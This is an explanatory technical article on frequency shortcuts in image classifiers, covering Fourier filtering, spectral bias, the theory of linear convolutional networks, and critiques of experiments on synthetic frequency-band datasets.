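# Frequency shortcuts in image classifiers: which frequency bands are learned first, and how the shortcuts carry over to new data

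## What a frequency shortcut is

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "trailer truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until it labels a large set of example pictures correctly. The procedure checks only the labels, so the network may learn to use parts of a picture that a person never would. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) found this in photographs of container ships. They split each photograph into its image frequencies, which are waves of brightness running across the whole frame, and removed 95% of them. The network still labelled 54% of the ships correctly, but it also labelled 19% of the other pictures "container ship" after the same treatment.

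A frequency shortcut is a small set of image frequencies that a classifier relies on to recognise a class, in place of the rest of the image. Such a classifier can do well on test pictures that resemble its training set but fail on a drawing or a foggy photograph. It can also do well on new pictures only because they happen to contain the same frequencies.

### Splitting an image into frequencies

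Broad, soft stripes across a picture are a low image frequency, and narrow stripes are a high one. The Fourier transform rewrites any picture as a sum of such stripe patterns. For a grey picture of $N$ by $N$ pixels, with brightness $I(x,y)$ at column $x$ and row $y$, it computes one number for every pair of whole numbers $u$ and $v$ from $-N/2$ to $N/2-1$:

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1} I(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i(ux+vy)/N}$$

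Here $u$ and $v$ are the numbers of cycles the stripes complete across and down the picture, and $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ is the image frequency in cycles per image, which many papers call "spatial frequency". At $u=v=0$ there are no stripes, only the overall brightness. The finest vertical stripes alternate from one pixel column to the next, so a picture 32 pixels wide has 16 cycles. For a colour picture, researchers usually transform the red, green and blue channels separately.

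Each $F(u,v)$ is a complex number. Its length is the amplitude, or how strong that set of stripes is, and its angle is the phase, which fixes where the stripes sit. The amplitudes of all the frequencies make up the amplitude spectrum. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) describes a standard manipulation called phase scrambling, which keeps every amplitude unchanged and randomises the phases. This breaks up the structure of the image, because edges and outlines exist only where many sets of stripes line up at the same place.

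Adding all the waves back together returns the original picture, so the transform loses nothing. But an edge that sits in one spot in the picture spreads over many frequencies. Harel, Rosner and colleagues (2026), in *When frequency domain classification is superior to spatial*, trained classifiers directly on the transformed images and attributed the resulting loss of accuracy to this lack of local features. The networks in most research on frequency shortcuts, including the one that recognised the ships, take ordinary pixels as input, and researchers use frequencies to describe what is in those pixels.

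Filtering takes three steps: transform the picture, multiply by a mask that sets the unwanted frequencies to zero, and transform back. A low-pass filter keeps the frequencies near zero and leaves a blurred picture. A high-pass filter keeps the fine detail and drops the broad areas of light and dark. A band-stop filter removes a range in between, and a band-pass filter keeps only that range. The mask can also be irregular. The container ship test used a dominant frequency map, a mask marking the few frequencies that matter most to a model's recognition of one class. These frequencies can be scattered over the whole spectrum.

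Researchers have no agreed definition of where "low" frequencies end. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, put the borders at 25% and 80% of the maximum frequency, while Wang and colleagues divided the spectrum into four even bands. He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, considered the border too hard to place and chose the width of their low-frequency square at random, up to half the width of the spectrum. Percentages can also mislead. A disc that reaches a quarter of the way from the centre of the spectrum to its side covers only about 5% of all the frequencies, because area grows with the square of the radius. "The lowest quarter" and "5% of the frequencies" can therefore refer to the same set. Depending on which frequencies it keeps, a 5% mask may preserve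 a complete blurred image or a sparse set of fine stripes.

### Networks, datasets and measures

Two model families recur in this research. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet and VGG, slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the picture and pass the results through a stack of layers. The number in a name such as ResNet18 or VGG16 is the number of layers. Vision transformers, or ViTs, cut the picture into square patches and compute how much each patch should influence the processing of every other patch. Models from the two families can be similar in size. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists 25.6 million adjustable parameters for ResNet-50 and 22 million for ViT-Small.

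The training sets differ far more. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet is a collection of photographs from the web. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that the name is ambiguous. The full collection has about 14 million images in 21,841 categories, but most papers use the name to mean ImageNet-1k, a subset with 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. ImageNet-10 is a ten-class version, small enough to make slow frequency-by-frequency analysis practical. Its classes are airliner, wagon, hummingbird, Siamese cat, ox, golden retriever, tailed frog, zebra, container ship and trailer truck.

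Four measures describe how a classifier treats a single class. Suppose a test set contains 50 pictures of zebras and 450 other pictures, and the classifier labels 60 pictures "zebra", 40 of them correctly.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, or recall | share of the zebras that get the label "zebra" | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | share of the other pictures that get the label "zebra" | 20/450 = 0.04 |
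| Precision | share of the "zebra" labels that are correct | 40/60 = 0.67 |
| F1 score | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.73 |

A classifier that labels every image "zebra" has a true positive rate of 1 for zebras, but also a false positive rate of 1. This matters when researchers test on filtered images, because a network may default to one label for images unlike its training data.

### From shortcut learning to frequency shortcuts

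The general concept of a shortcut predates that of a frequency shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. For example, if most cows in the training images are on grassland, a network may use the grass to identify them and then miss a cow on a beach.

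They also give a toy example in which a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star sits at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. These rules work equally well on in-distribution test data, meaning new pictures drawn in the same way as the training set, so telling them apart takes out-of-distribution data, which differ from the training set in some systematic respect. A simple three-layer network dropped to random guessing when the objects moved to other positions, so it had learned to go by position. A person would call shape the intended rule, but the other rules fit the training pictures equally well.

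The usual explanation for why training settles on position is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the easiest features that reduce the loss (the number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are). *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs in order to classify as well as that feature allows. Colour separates swans from bears with close to one straight cut, but it gets polar bears wrong. Shape would do better but needs a more complicated boundary. On synthetic data built around this definition, the paper's networks used only the simplest feature, even where the complex features predicted the label better. Shah and colleagues present the extension of this extreme result to photographs as a conjecture.

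Some shortcuts can be found by looking at the images. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the Pascal VOC dataset carry a source tag, and Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, cite it as a cue that models have used to recognise horses. A statistical regularity in a few hundred frequencies is much harder to see. Shunxin Wang, Raymond Veldhuis, Christoph Brune and Nicola Strisciuglio, of the University of Twente, started from this difficulty in a 2022 workshop paper, *Frequency Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*. They proposed the term "frequency shortcut", looked for shortcuts by removing frequencies, and found that the shortcuts often corresponded to textures.

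Wang and colleagues presented the fuller study, with the container ships, at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in 2023. They criticised their own first algorithm because its results depended heavily on the order in which it removed frequencies. The new algorithm removes one frequency at a time from the images of a class, records how much the loss rises, and ranks the frequencies by that rise. The top few per cent form the class's dominant frequency map. The researchers then filter the whole test set to keep only the frequencies in one class's map, and check how the network labels the filtered images. They identify a frequency shortcut when the true positive rate and the false positive rate for that class are both high, meaning that the network recognises the class from those few frequencies but also assigns images of other classes to it. The study also broadened the idea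 beyond textures to include shapes and colours.

Later definitions differ in what they count as a shortcut. In their 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues require only that the true positive rate on filtered test images exceed a chosen threshold, and no longer consider the false positive rate. In the 2023 tests, for example, ResNet18 recognised 80% of the Siamese cats from 5% of the frequencies, but gave the label "Siamese cat" to fewer than 4% of the other filtered pictures. The 2023 paper does not list the Siamese cat among that network's shortcuts, but the 2025 rule would include it at any threshold below 0.8. He and colleagues stress that the classifier uses the frequencies in place of semantic information. Şirin and colleagues define only a low-frequency shortcut, and they require that in-distribution accuracy improve when the low frequencies are removed.

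Frequency shortcuts also fit the broader idea of a shortcut only loosely. Under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, a rule that still works on out-of-distribution tests is not a shortcut. Neither of the Twente criteria includes such a test, and the 2025 paper reports frequency shortcuts alongside good accuracy on some out-of-distribution data. Finding a frequency shortcut therefore shows what a network relies on, but not whether that reliance is harmful.

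### Image frequency and response frequency

A well-known result holds that neural networks learn low frequencies first. "Frequency" in that result describes how rapidly a network's output changes as its input changes, not spatial frequency within an image. The result therefore does not imply that shortcuts must sit in the low image frequencies, or that networks learn fine detail later, if at all.

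*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) begins by separating two meanings of "frequency". Image frequency is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to its neighbours. Response frequency is how quickly the network's output changes as its input changes, for instance as one pixel gets brighter. The paper means only response frequency, as does *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2019). Rahaman and colleagues use "spectral bias" for the tendency of networks to fit functions of low response frequency first.

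A very small classifier shows how far apart the two can be. Take a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Add up the brightness of all the even columns and subtract that of all the odd columns:

$$s(I)=\sum_{x,y}(-1)^x\,I(x,y)$$

This score compares the picture with a grating of the finest possible vertical stripes. A plain grey picture scores 0. If the even columns have brightness 0.6 and the odd columns 0.4, the score is 102.4. The sum is the Fourier transform's formula for that one frequency, so adding a wave of any other frequency to the picture doesn't change the score.

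As a function of its input, though, the score is linear. Brightening a pixel by 0.1 always changes the score by 0.1, up or down depending on the pixel, whatever the rest of the picture looks like. Because the score doesn't oscillate as the input changes, its response frequency is as low as that of any function that is not constant. It is also the simplest kind of feature by Shah and colleagues' definition, since a single linear boundary separates striped pictures from plain ones.

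For the reverse case, let $m$ be the average brightness of the picture, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let the score be $\sin(40\pi m)$. This score depends only on the zero image frequency, but it has a high response frequency because it goes through twenty full cycles as the picture brightens from black to white. A bias towards low response frequencies would make this score slow to learn and the grating score quick to learn, which is the opposite of what "low frequencies first" suggests to someone thinking about image frequencies.

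Some researchers conflate image frequencies with response frequencies. Wang and colleagues (2023) contrast their findings with earlier work, saying that the low-first result holds for regression (predicting a number) but that nobody had verified it for classification. However, Xu and colleagues had already trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that they also learned low response frequencies first. The two sets of findings do not conflict, because Wang's concern image frequencies and Xu's concern response frequencies. Chang and colleagues measure simplicity bias in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, by dividing a model's sensitivity to low image frequencies by its sensitivity to high ones. By this measure, the grating score would have the weakest possible simplicity bias, even though it is linear. The ratio may still be informative about CLIP, but it assumes that low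 image frequencies are the simple ones.

He and colleagues distinguish response frequency from image frequency and say that misconceptions about the distinction are widespread. On their account, networks learn low response frequencies first, but the order in which they learn image frequencies depends on the dataset. They add that low image frequencies usually dominate the statistics of real photographs, so networks might well learn those first in most cases too.

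## Theory: which image frequencies gradient descent favours

He and colleagues claim that the dataset determines the order in which image frequencies are learned. They base this on a calculation for a very simple convolutional network. The calculation deals with image frequency directly, while spectral bias concerns response frequency and is supported by far more experiments. Both theories describe gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

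### Slow functions first

Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve made by adding ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles between 0 and 1 in steps of 5. When all the waves had the same amplitude, the network reproduced the slowest first and the fastest last. The order stayed the same when the amplitudes increased with frequency, from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so that the fast waves contributed most to the loss. In a similar test on a trained network, small random changes to the weights damaged its reproduction of the fast waves much more than the slow ones.

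Their explanation starts from the network's rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A network of such units computes a function made of straight pieces joined at corners. In such a function, the strength of high response frequencies falls off at least as fast as $1/k^2$, where $k$ is the response frequency, and the size of the weights limits the strength of every frequency. Weights can only grow gradually during training, so the network learns high response frequencies late.

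Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, reach a similar result by a different method. They prove that training splits into separate directions, each with its own speed, and that slowly varying functions are learned fastest when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, which photographs are not. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) does not limit its analysis to particular architectures, and it attributes the ordering to the smoothness of the functions that networks compute.

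Measuring response frequency on images is hard because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 input values, too many dimensions for computing a Fourier transform. Xu and colleagues used two substitutes. In the first, they compared the labels with the network's outputs frequency by frequency, but only along the direction in which the training images vary most. In the second, they replaced each image's label with a weighted average of the labels of similar images, and treated this average as the slowly varying part of the labelling and the remainder as the fast part. The network's relative error fell faster on the slow part in every case, including a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10.

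An earlier paper, *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018), had limited the claim to functions in which low frequencies dominate, and found that they dominate the labels of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In these datasets, the low-frequency part of the labelling is therefore also the strongest. The sine waves whose amplitudes rise with frequency are better evidence that networks favour low frequencies even when those are weak.

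### What happens in modern classifiers

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, blended one test image into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps, and recorded the classifier's class probabilities at each step. A Fourier transform of these probabilities along the path shows how much of the change is rapid. For CIFAR-10 they used 200 pairs of images within each class and 200 pairs for each of the 45 combinations of two classes.

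During training, the share of high response frequencies rose on paths between classes and fell on paths within a class. A real classifier thus becomes smoother inside each class and changes more sharply between classes, so "low first, then high" is too simple a description. More accurate CIFAR-10 models showed a wider split, whether the accuracy came from a better architecture, more data or data augmentation. The split also widened on ImageNet, but the fall within classes was less consistent. ResNets showed the fall. In CoAtNets, which combine convolution with transformer attention, the within-class frequencies also rose, though more slowly than those between classes. Because the method uses blends of two photographs, it partly measures behaviour on pictures that a classifier would never meet in use.

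One of their experiments connects the two kinds of frequency. They softened the training labels by an amount that went up and down as an image contained more or less of a particular stripe pattern. They kept the response frequency of this label noise fixed and changed only the coarseness of the stripes. The network picked up the noise most readily when the stripes had a low image frequency, though not when the frequency was zero. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues offer three possible causes:

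- photographs vary more along these coarse directions, which gives the network more varied examples to learn from;
- the high image frequencies in photographs have small amplitudes;
- convolution itself may favour coarse patterns, whatever the data.

They could not tell which of these was at work, or whether several were.

Spectral bias doesn't explain which image frequencies are learned first either. A score for coarse stripes is linear in the pixels, like the grating score in the previous section, so a preference for slowly varying functions gives no reason to learn one before the other.

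### The linear network, step by step

In *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023) analysed a network small enough that a few equations describe its training. It has one convolutional layer with a single kernel as large as the image ($n$ by $n$ pixels), followed by one fully connected layer. There are no ReLUs, so the output is a linear function of the pixels. The kernel wraps around the image's edges, the weights start small and random, and the loss is the squared error.

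The derivation begins with the class averages. Write an image as a column $x$ of $n^2$ pixel values, and its label as a column $y$ with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Averaging the product over the training set gives a matrix:

$$\Sigma=\langle y\,x^{\mathsf T}\rangle$$

Each row is the average image of one class, multiplied by that class's share of the data. A singular value decomposition then rewrites this matrix as a sum of simple parts:

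$$\Sigma=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha\,u_\alpha\,\phi_\alpha^{\mathsf T}$$

Here $\phi_\alpha$ is the singular vector, a pattern with the same dimensions as an image. The entries of the column $u_\alpha$, which may be negative, give the amount of the pattern in each class average, and $s_\alpha$ is the pattern's overall strength. For the airplanes, automobiles, birds and cats of CIFAR-10, after the overall average is subtracted, the first pattern shows a central object against blue and mainly picks out airplanes. The next shows a vague, reddish front view of a car. The last shows a central object on a mostly green background and picks out birds.

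Convolution now brings in the image frequencies. Let a hat denote a Fourier coefficient (scaled by $1/n$), and let $j$ stand for one image frequency, with its number of cycles across and down. Convolving the image with the kernel $k$ multiplies each of the image's frequencies by the kernel's own coefficient there:

$$\widehat{(k*x)}_j=n\,\hat k_j\,\hat x_j$$

The kernel can scale each frequency separately. It can strengthen or weaken stripes of a given width and direction, but it can't treat two patterns differently if they consist of the same frequencies.

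Training has to bring the network's predictions into line with the labels. Let $a_\alpha$ be the strength with which the current predictions reproduce pattern $\alpha$. It starts near zero, and learning of that pattern ends when $a_\alpha=s_\alpha$. For a frequency that belongs to this pattern only, gradient descent changes the kernel at the rate

$$\frac{d|\hat k_j|}{dt}=n\lambda\,|\hat w_j|\,|\hat\phi_{\alpha,j}|\,(s_\alpha-a_\alpha)$$

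where $\lambda$ is the learning rate and $\hat w_j$ is the weight that the fully connected layer puts on frequency $j$. Each factor has a plain reason. Turning up a slider helps only if the next layer uses that frequency, if the pattern contains it, and if some error is left to remove.

From small random starting values, the two layers soon reach matching weights, so that $|\hat w_j|=|\hat k_j|$. Substituting this and multiplying both sides by $2|\hat k_j|$ gives the central result:

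$$\frac{d|\hat k_j|^2}{dt}=2n\lambda\,|\hat k_j|^2\,|\hat\phi_{\alpha,j}|\,(s_\alpha-a_\alpha)$$

The squared weight on a frequency grows at a rate proportional to its current size, the strength of that frequency in the singular vector, and the remaining gap. Because the rate depends on the current size, growth is at first exponential, and it is faster for stronger frequencies. A modest difference in strength can therefore become a very large difference in weight.

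### Two frequencies, one twice as strong

Suppose a pattern contains only two frequencies, with strengths 2 and 1, and both squared weights start at 0.0001. Call the squared weights $K_1$ and $K_2$. The gap is the same for both frequencies at every moment, so $K_1$ always grows at twice the percentage rate of $K_2$. It follows that

$$\frac{K_1}{0.0001}=\left(\frac{K_2}{0.0001}\right)^2$$

When the weaker frequency's squared weight has grown tenfold, the stronger one's has grown a hundredfold. Each frequency contributes its strength times its squared weight to the prediction. With units chosen so that training ends when $2K_1+K_2=2$, the numbers are:

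| Point in training | Squared weight, strength 2 | Squared weight, strength 1 | Share of the prediction from the stronger frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 67% |
| Weaker one has grown tenfold | 0.01 | 0.001 | 95% |
| End | 0.995 | 0.010 | 99.5% |

The weaker frequency is half as strong in the data as the other, but it ends up contributing almost nothing because the stronger one eliminates the training error before the weaker one has had time to grow. Smaller starting weights make the result even more uneven. For the two to end up equal, the weaker frequency's squared starting weight would have to be about 80 times as large as the stronger one's.

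Pinson and colleagues call this outcome the "dominant frequency bias". The equation does not depend on whether a frequency is high or low. They checked the theory on images 16 pixels wide in which each class was a single wave. The striped classes had about 5.4, 7.1 and 4 cycles per image, with amplitudes of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. The theory predicts that the network learns patterns in rapid steps, from strongest to weakest as measured by $s_\alpha$, and the measured curves matched this prediction. The network learned the coarsest stripes, at 4 cycles, last because they were the faintest.

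Still, they expect classifiers to learn low image frequencies first in many cases, because broad differences between classes tend to be both strong and coarse. They leave the exact relation between this effect and spectral bias to later work.

Five years earlier, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, had found a similar preference for few frequencies by looking at where training ends. They assumed two classes that a linear rule can separate, full-size kernels, and training that drives the loss to zero. Under further technical conditions, a linear convolutional network with $L$ layers then settles on a rule $\beta$ that keeps

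$$\sum_j|\hat\beta_j|^{2/L}$$

small, in the sense that no slight adjustment of the rule would reduce it to first order, while still separating the classes by a fixed margin. Fully connected linear networks keep the ordinary sum of squares small instead, whatever their depth. Both kinds of network can represent exactly the same linear rules, so the difference comes entirely from how gradient descent moves through their weights.

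In an example with the two frequencies above, one class contains the pattern and the other its negative, and a correct answer with the fixed margin requires $2\beta_1+\beta_2=1$. A convolutional network with two layers minimises $|\beta_1|+|\beta_2|$, which gives $\beta_1=0.5$ and $\beta_2=0$. Minimising the sum of squares instead gives 0.4 and 0.2, which uses both frequencies. Adding layers strengthens the convolutional network's bias towards few frequencies. Gunasekar and colleagues do not address the order in which the frequencies appear during training, and they warn that the small kernels of practical networks may change the result.

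### Where the linear theory stops fitting

The simple form of Pinson and colleagues' equation requires that different patterns share no frequencies and that the images within a class be nearly identical. Photographs meet neither condition. To see how much this matters, the researchers trained the same kind of network on simple geometric shapes and on the four CIFAR-10 classes. On both datasets, the kernel still came to rely on a small set of frequencies, mainly the strong ones in the patterns learned so far.

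Sharing does give some frequencies a head start, like the one the weaker frequency needed in the example. A frequency that grew while the network learned the first pattern already has a large weight when the network starts on the second. Early patterns can therefore determine which frequencies the network uses for later ones. This resembles a shortcut, because the network may keep using frequencies that helped with one distinction even where others are stronger.

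Pinson and colleagues then trained deeper networks on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with four convolutional layers and kernels 8 pixels wide. One version was linear, and the other had ReLUs and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. Both learned the class-average patterns in steps, the nonlinear one with a delay, and ended up reproducing them equally strongly. The nonlinear network still reached a lower loss, which the class averages can't explain. The researchers suggest that it had also learned structure that disappears when images are averaged. They report no kernel spectra for these deeper networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few frequencies also come to dominate in a nonlinear network.

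The linear theory may work best early in training, because *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reports that deep networks first learn what is essentially a linear classifier and only later something more complex. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small random batches of the training data. The paper leaves the reason for the linear start as an open problem.

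### Stripes that average to grey

Texture is a case where averaging removes exactly the information that a classifier needs. The following calculation does not appear in Pinson and colleagues' paper, but it uses only their definitions. Take a class of vertical gratings that all have the same stripe width and contrast, each shifted sideways by a random amount:

$$x(p)=0.5+0.2\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi u p}{n}+\theta\right)$$

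Here $p$ is the pixel column, $u$ the number of cycles, and $\theta$ a random phase between 0 and $2\pi$. At any pixel, bright and dark stripes are equally common across the class, so the average image is plain grey with brightness 0.5, and its Fourier coefficient at $u$ is zero.

A second class has stripes of another width, and its average is the same plain grey. The two rows of $\Sigma$ are identical, so no singular vector separates the classes, and the linear network learns to give each class a score of one half for every picture. Every grating in the first class has the same amplitude at $u$, so averaging the amplitudes gives the amplitude of a single image and preserves the full difference between the classes. Taking the amplitude of the average image instead gives zero.

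With a finite training set, the cancellation isn't perfect. The leftover amplitude shrinks as one over the square root of the number of images, so with 5,000 images per class, as in CIFAR-10, the average typically keeps about 1.4% of the original amplitude. A linear network could fit this remainder, but its phase depends on which images happened to be in the sample, so the fit would be useless on new gratings.

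A single nonlinear step is enough to solve the problem. Convolving a grating with a kernel tuned to $u$ produces a wave of positive and negative responses that cancel when averaged over the picture. A ReLU removes the negative half, and the average of what remains is about a third of the wave's amplitude, almost regardless of where the stripes sit. The same kernel gives no response to the other class. A small convolutional network with ReLUs and an averaging layer can therefore separate the classes perfectly, while a threshold on a linear score classifies at most three-quarters of the gratings correctly.

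The equation in Pinson and colleagues' theory can only favour a texture whose phase is roughly the same across a class, such as a watermark in a fixed corner or a regular camera artefact. Zebras stand in different places in different photographs, so their stripes do not line up. This casts doubt on Pinson and colleagues' suggestion that, because textures concentrate their strength in few frequencies, the theory could help explain why convolutional networks often rely on texture rather than shape. For textures like zebra stripes, the relevant quantity is closer to the average amplitude spectrum of each class, which Wang and colleagues compare when they study natural images.

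He et al. use the equation to explain frequency shortcuts in general and to motivate changes to the training data. That explanation needs an extra step for shortcuts made of movable textures, because the equation has not been derived for the nonlinear networks that can detect them.

### Averages first, then variation

Work on the statistics that networks use suggests what such a step might look like. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) propose that a classifier first uses the class means, then the covariance (how pairs of pixels vary together), and later higher-order statistics, which involve more pixels at once. They derive the sequence for a single artificial neuron on a toy dataset. Its weights first point along the difference between the two class means, then turn towards Fisher's linear discriminant,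 a standard rule that also accounts for variation within each class.

For image frequencies, this second stage could reverse the order of the first, though this is an extrapolation from the formula and not one of the paper's findings. If frequencies vary independently within a class, Fisher's rule weights each frequency by the difference between the class means divided by the variance at that frequency. Amplitudes in natural photographs fall roughly in inverse proportion to frequency, so stripes with 2 cycles have about four times the amplitude, and 16 times the variance, of stripes with 8. If the class means differ by 2 units at the low frequency and 1 at the high one, the first stage weights the low frequency twice as heavily. In the second stage, dividing these differences by variances of 16 and 1 gives the high frequency eight times the weight of the low one. Pinson and colleagues' equation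 does not show this reversal because it assumes almost no variation within a class.

Refinetti and colleagues also tested the idea on a ResNet18 by replacing CIFAR-10 with three imitations. The crudest consisted of random images that matched only the mean and covariance of each class. Image-generating networks produced the two better ones. The researchers trained one copy of the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and one on each imitation, all from the same initial weights, and tested every copy on real CIFAR-10 images. The copy trained on the crudest imitation was as accurate as the one trained on real images for about the first 50 steps. For the better imitations, the match lasted about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

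The randomly shifted gratings differ in their covariance, because two pixels one full stripe apart are always equally bright and that distance depends on the stripe width. More generally, a class's mean and covariance together determine the average squared amplitude of every image frequency, but not the alignment of phases that creates edges and outlines. The crude imitations therefore keep the average strength of each frequency in a class but lose most of its shapes. For about 50 steps, a network trained only on these imitations classified real photographs as accurately as one trained on real photographs. This is consistent with an early reliance on frequency content, though the two networks may have used different features to reach the same accuracy. The experiment also does not separate coarse image frequencies from fine ones.

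## Experiments on synthetic images with a built-in frequency bias

Photographs contain both low and high frequencies, and the low ones are usually stronger. Wang and colleagues therefore generated synthetic images, choosing which frequencies each class contained, to test whether a network can learn a class early when high frequencies distinguish it from the others.

### Building the four datasets

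Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of four classes, C0 to C3. The researchers divide the spectrum evenly into four frequency bands, from B1 (the broadest stripes) to B4 (the finest). To make a picture, they draw at least eight frequencies from the bands that its class allows and apply the inverse Fourier transform. The probability of a draw depends on the radius $r$, which is the image frequency in cycles per image:

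$$\Pr(r)\propto\frac{1}{r+1}$$

A constant factor makes the probabilities add up to 1. A radius of 1 is eight times as likely as a radius of 15 (1/2 against 1/16 before scaling), which imitates how low frequencies dominate in photographs.

The four datasets differ in which band they reserve for C3. In the dataset Syn_B1 it is B1, in Syn_B2 it is B2, and so on:

| Dataset | Bands of C0 and C1 | Bands of C2 | Band of C3 |
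|---|---|---|---|
| Syn_B1 | B2, B3, B4 | all four | B1 |
| Syn_B2 | B1, B3, B4 | all four | B2 |
| Syn_B3 | B1, B2, B4 | all four | B3 |
| Syn_B4 | B1, B2, B3 | all four | B4 |

Every C0 picture also has a diagonal pattern made of the eight frequencies with $u=v=1,3,5,\dots,15$, two in each band. They look like slanted stripes, from very broad to very fine. The researchers filter these frequencies out of the other classes. C0 and C1 therefore differ only in the pattern, and C1 and C2 only in the reserved band. According to Wang and colleagues, people easily pick out C0 and C3 but can hardly see the difference between C1 and C2, although the networks learn it.

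The written recipe omits some details needed to rebuild the datasets, though the researchers have published their code and data. It doesn't specify the amplitudes or phases of the sampled frequencies. If the phases are random, the average picture of C1, C2 or C3 is plain grey, and Pinson and colleagues' theory doesn't apply to these classes. The recipe also doesn't ensure that every C2 picture contains a frequency from every band. A C2 picture with no frequency from the reserved band can't be distinguished from a C1 picture. Imperfect filtering also left slight differences between the classes at the diagonal frequencies.

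### C3 comes first

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet18, ResNet9, VGG16 and AlexNet on each dataset for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set. They used stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of 128 and an initial learning rate of 0.01. For the first 500 weight updates, they computed the F1 score of every class.

C3 generally had the highest score at the start, whichever band it occupied and whichever network was used. In ResNet18, C0 had the second highest. The researchers conclude that a classifier can learn either low or high image frequencies first, depending on which distinguish the classes best.

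The published results don't settle whether C3 takes longer to learn when its band is high. Wang and colleagues show the F1 scores as colour maps, on a scale from 0.4 to 1 without printed values, and they compare classes only within a dataset. Even exact scores would be hard to compare across datasets, because the bands may not contain equal numbers of frequencies. If the bands are square rings of equal width, for instance, B4 contains seven times as many frequencies as B1, so the C3 pictures in Syn_B4 are far more varied than those in Syn_B1.

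A bigger problem with the conclusion is that an early high score for C3 in Syn_B4 is compatible with a network that learns low image frequencies first. C3 is the only class in that dataset without coarse or medium stripes, so a network that responded only to these stripes, and had learned nothing about B4, could still recognise C3 by their absence. The other datasets have the same ambiguity, because C3 always shares its band with C2 and is the only class that lacks all three other bands.

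One way to help resolve this would be to remove C3's own band from the test images and see which label the classifier gives the filtered images. None of the published filtering results include this test.

C3 is both the most distinctive class and the simplest. Wang and colleagues rank the classes from visually simplest to most complex as C3, C0, then C1 and C2 about equal, and the networks learned C3 and C0 first. The experiment can't show whether networks would also learn a class early if it had a distinctive frequency band but complex images.

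### Removing half of the spectrum

The second experiment tests the trained networks on pictures from which the researchers have removed two of the four bands. They report the outcome as a relative confusion matrix. An ordinary confusion matrix counts how many pictures of each true class receive each label, and the relative version gives the change in these counts after filtering, as a percentage of the class:

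$$\Delta^{C_i,C_j}=\frac{\text{Pred}_{\text{filtered}}^{C_i,C_j}-\text{Pred}_{\text{original}}^{C_i,C_j}}{N_{C_i}}\times 100$$

$\text{Pred}^{C_i,C_j}$ is the number of pictures of class $C_i$ that the network labels $C_j$, and $N_{C_i}$ is the number of test pictures in the class. The published entries are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 per class. Each row adds up to zero, because a picture that loses one label gains another. When $i=j$, the entry is the change in the class's true positive rate. For ResNet18, these entries are:

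| Dataset | Bands kept | C0 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn_B1 | B1, B4 | −1.8 | −1.2 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Syn_B2 | B2, B4 | −0.6 | +1.0 | −9.0 | −0.4 |
| Syn_B3 | B3, B4 | −1.4 | −0.4 | −18.4 | 0.0 |
| Syn_B4 | B1, B4 | −1.2 | −47.2 | +1.0 | 0.0 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the changes of −1 and +1 for C2. They designed this class to span the whole spectrum, so a network that recognises it just as well from two bands is probably using a frequency shortcut. They interpret the C0 column the same way, because ResNet18 still recognises the class when only four of the eight diagonal frequencies remain. The zeros for C3 are uninformative because every test keeps C3's only band.

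The other networks show broadly the same pattern. C2 changes by at most 3.8 points in Syn_B1 and Syn_B4 but falls by 21 to 26 points in Syn_B3. AlexNet is less stable on C0, losing 14 points in Syn_B3.

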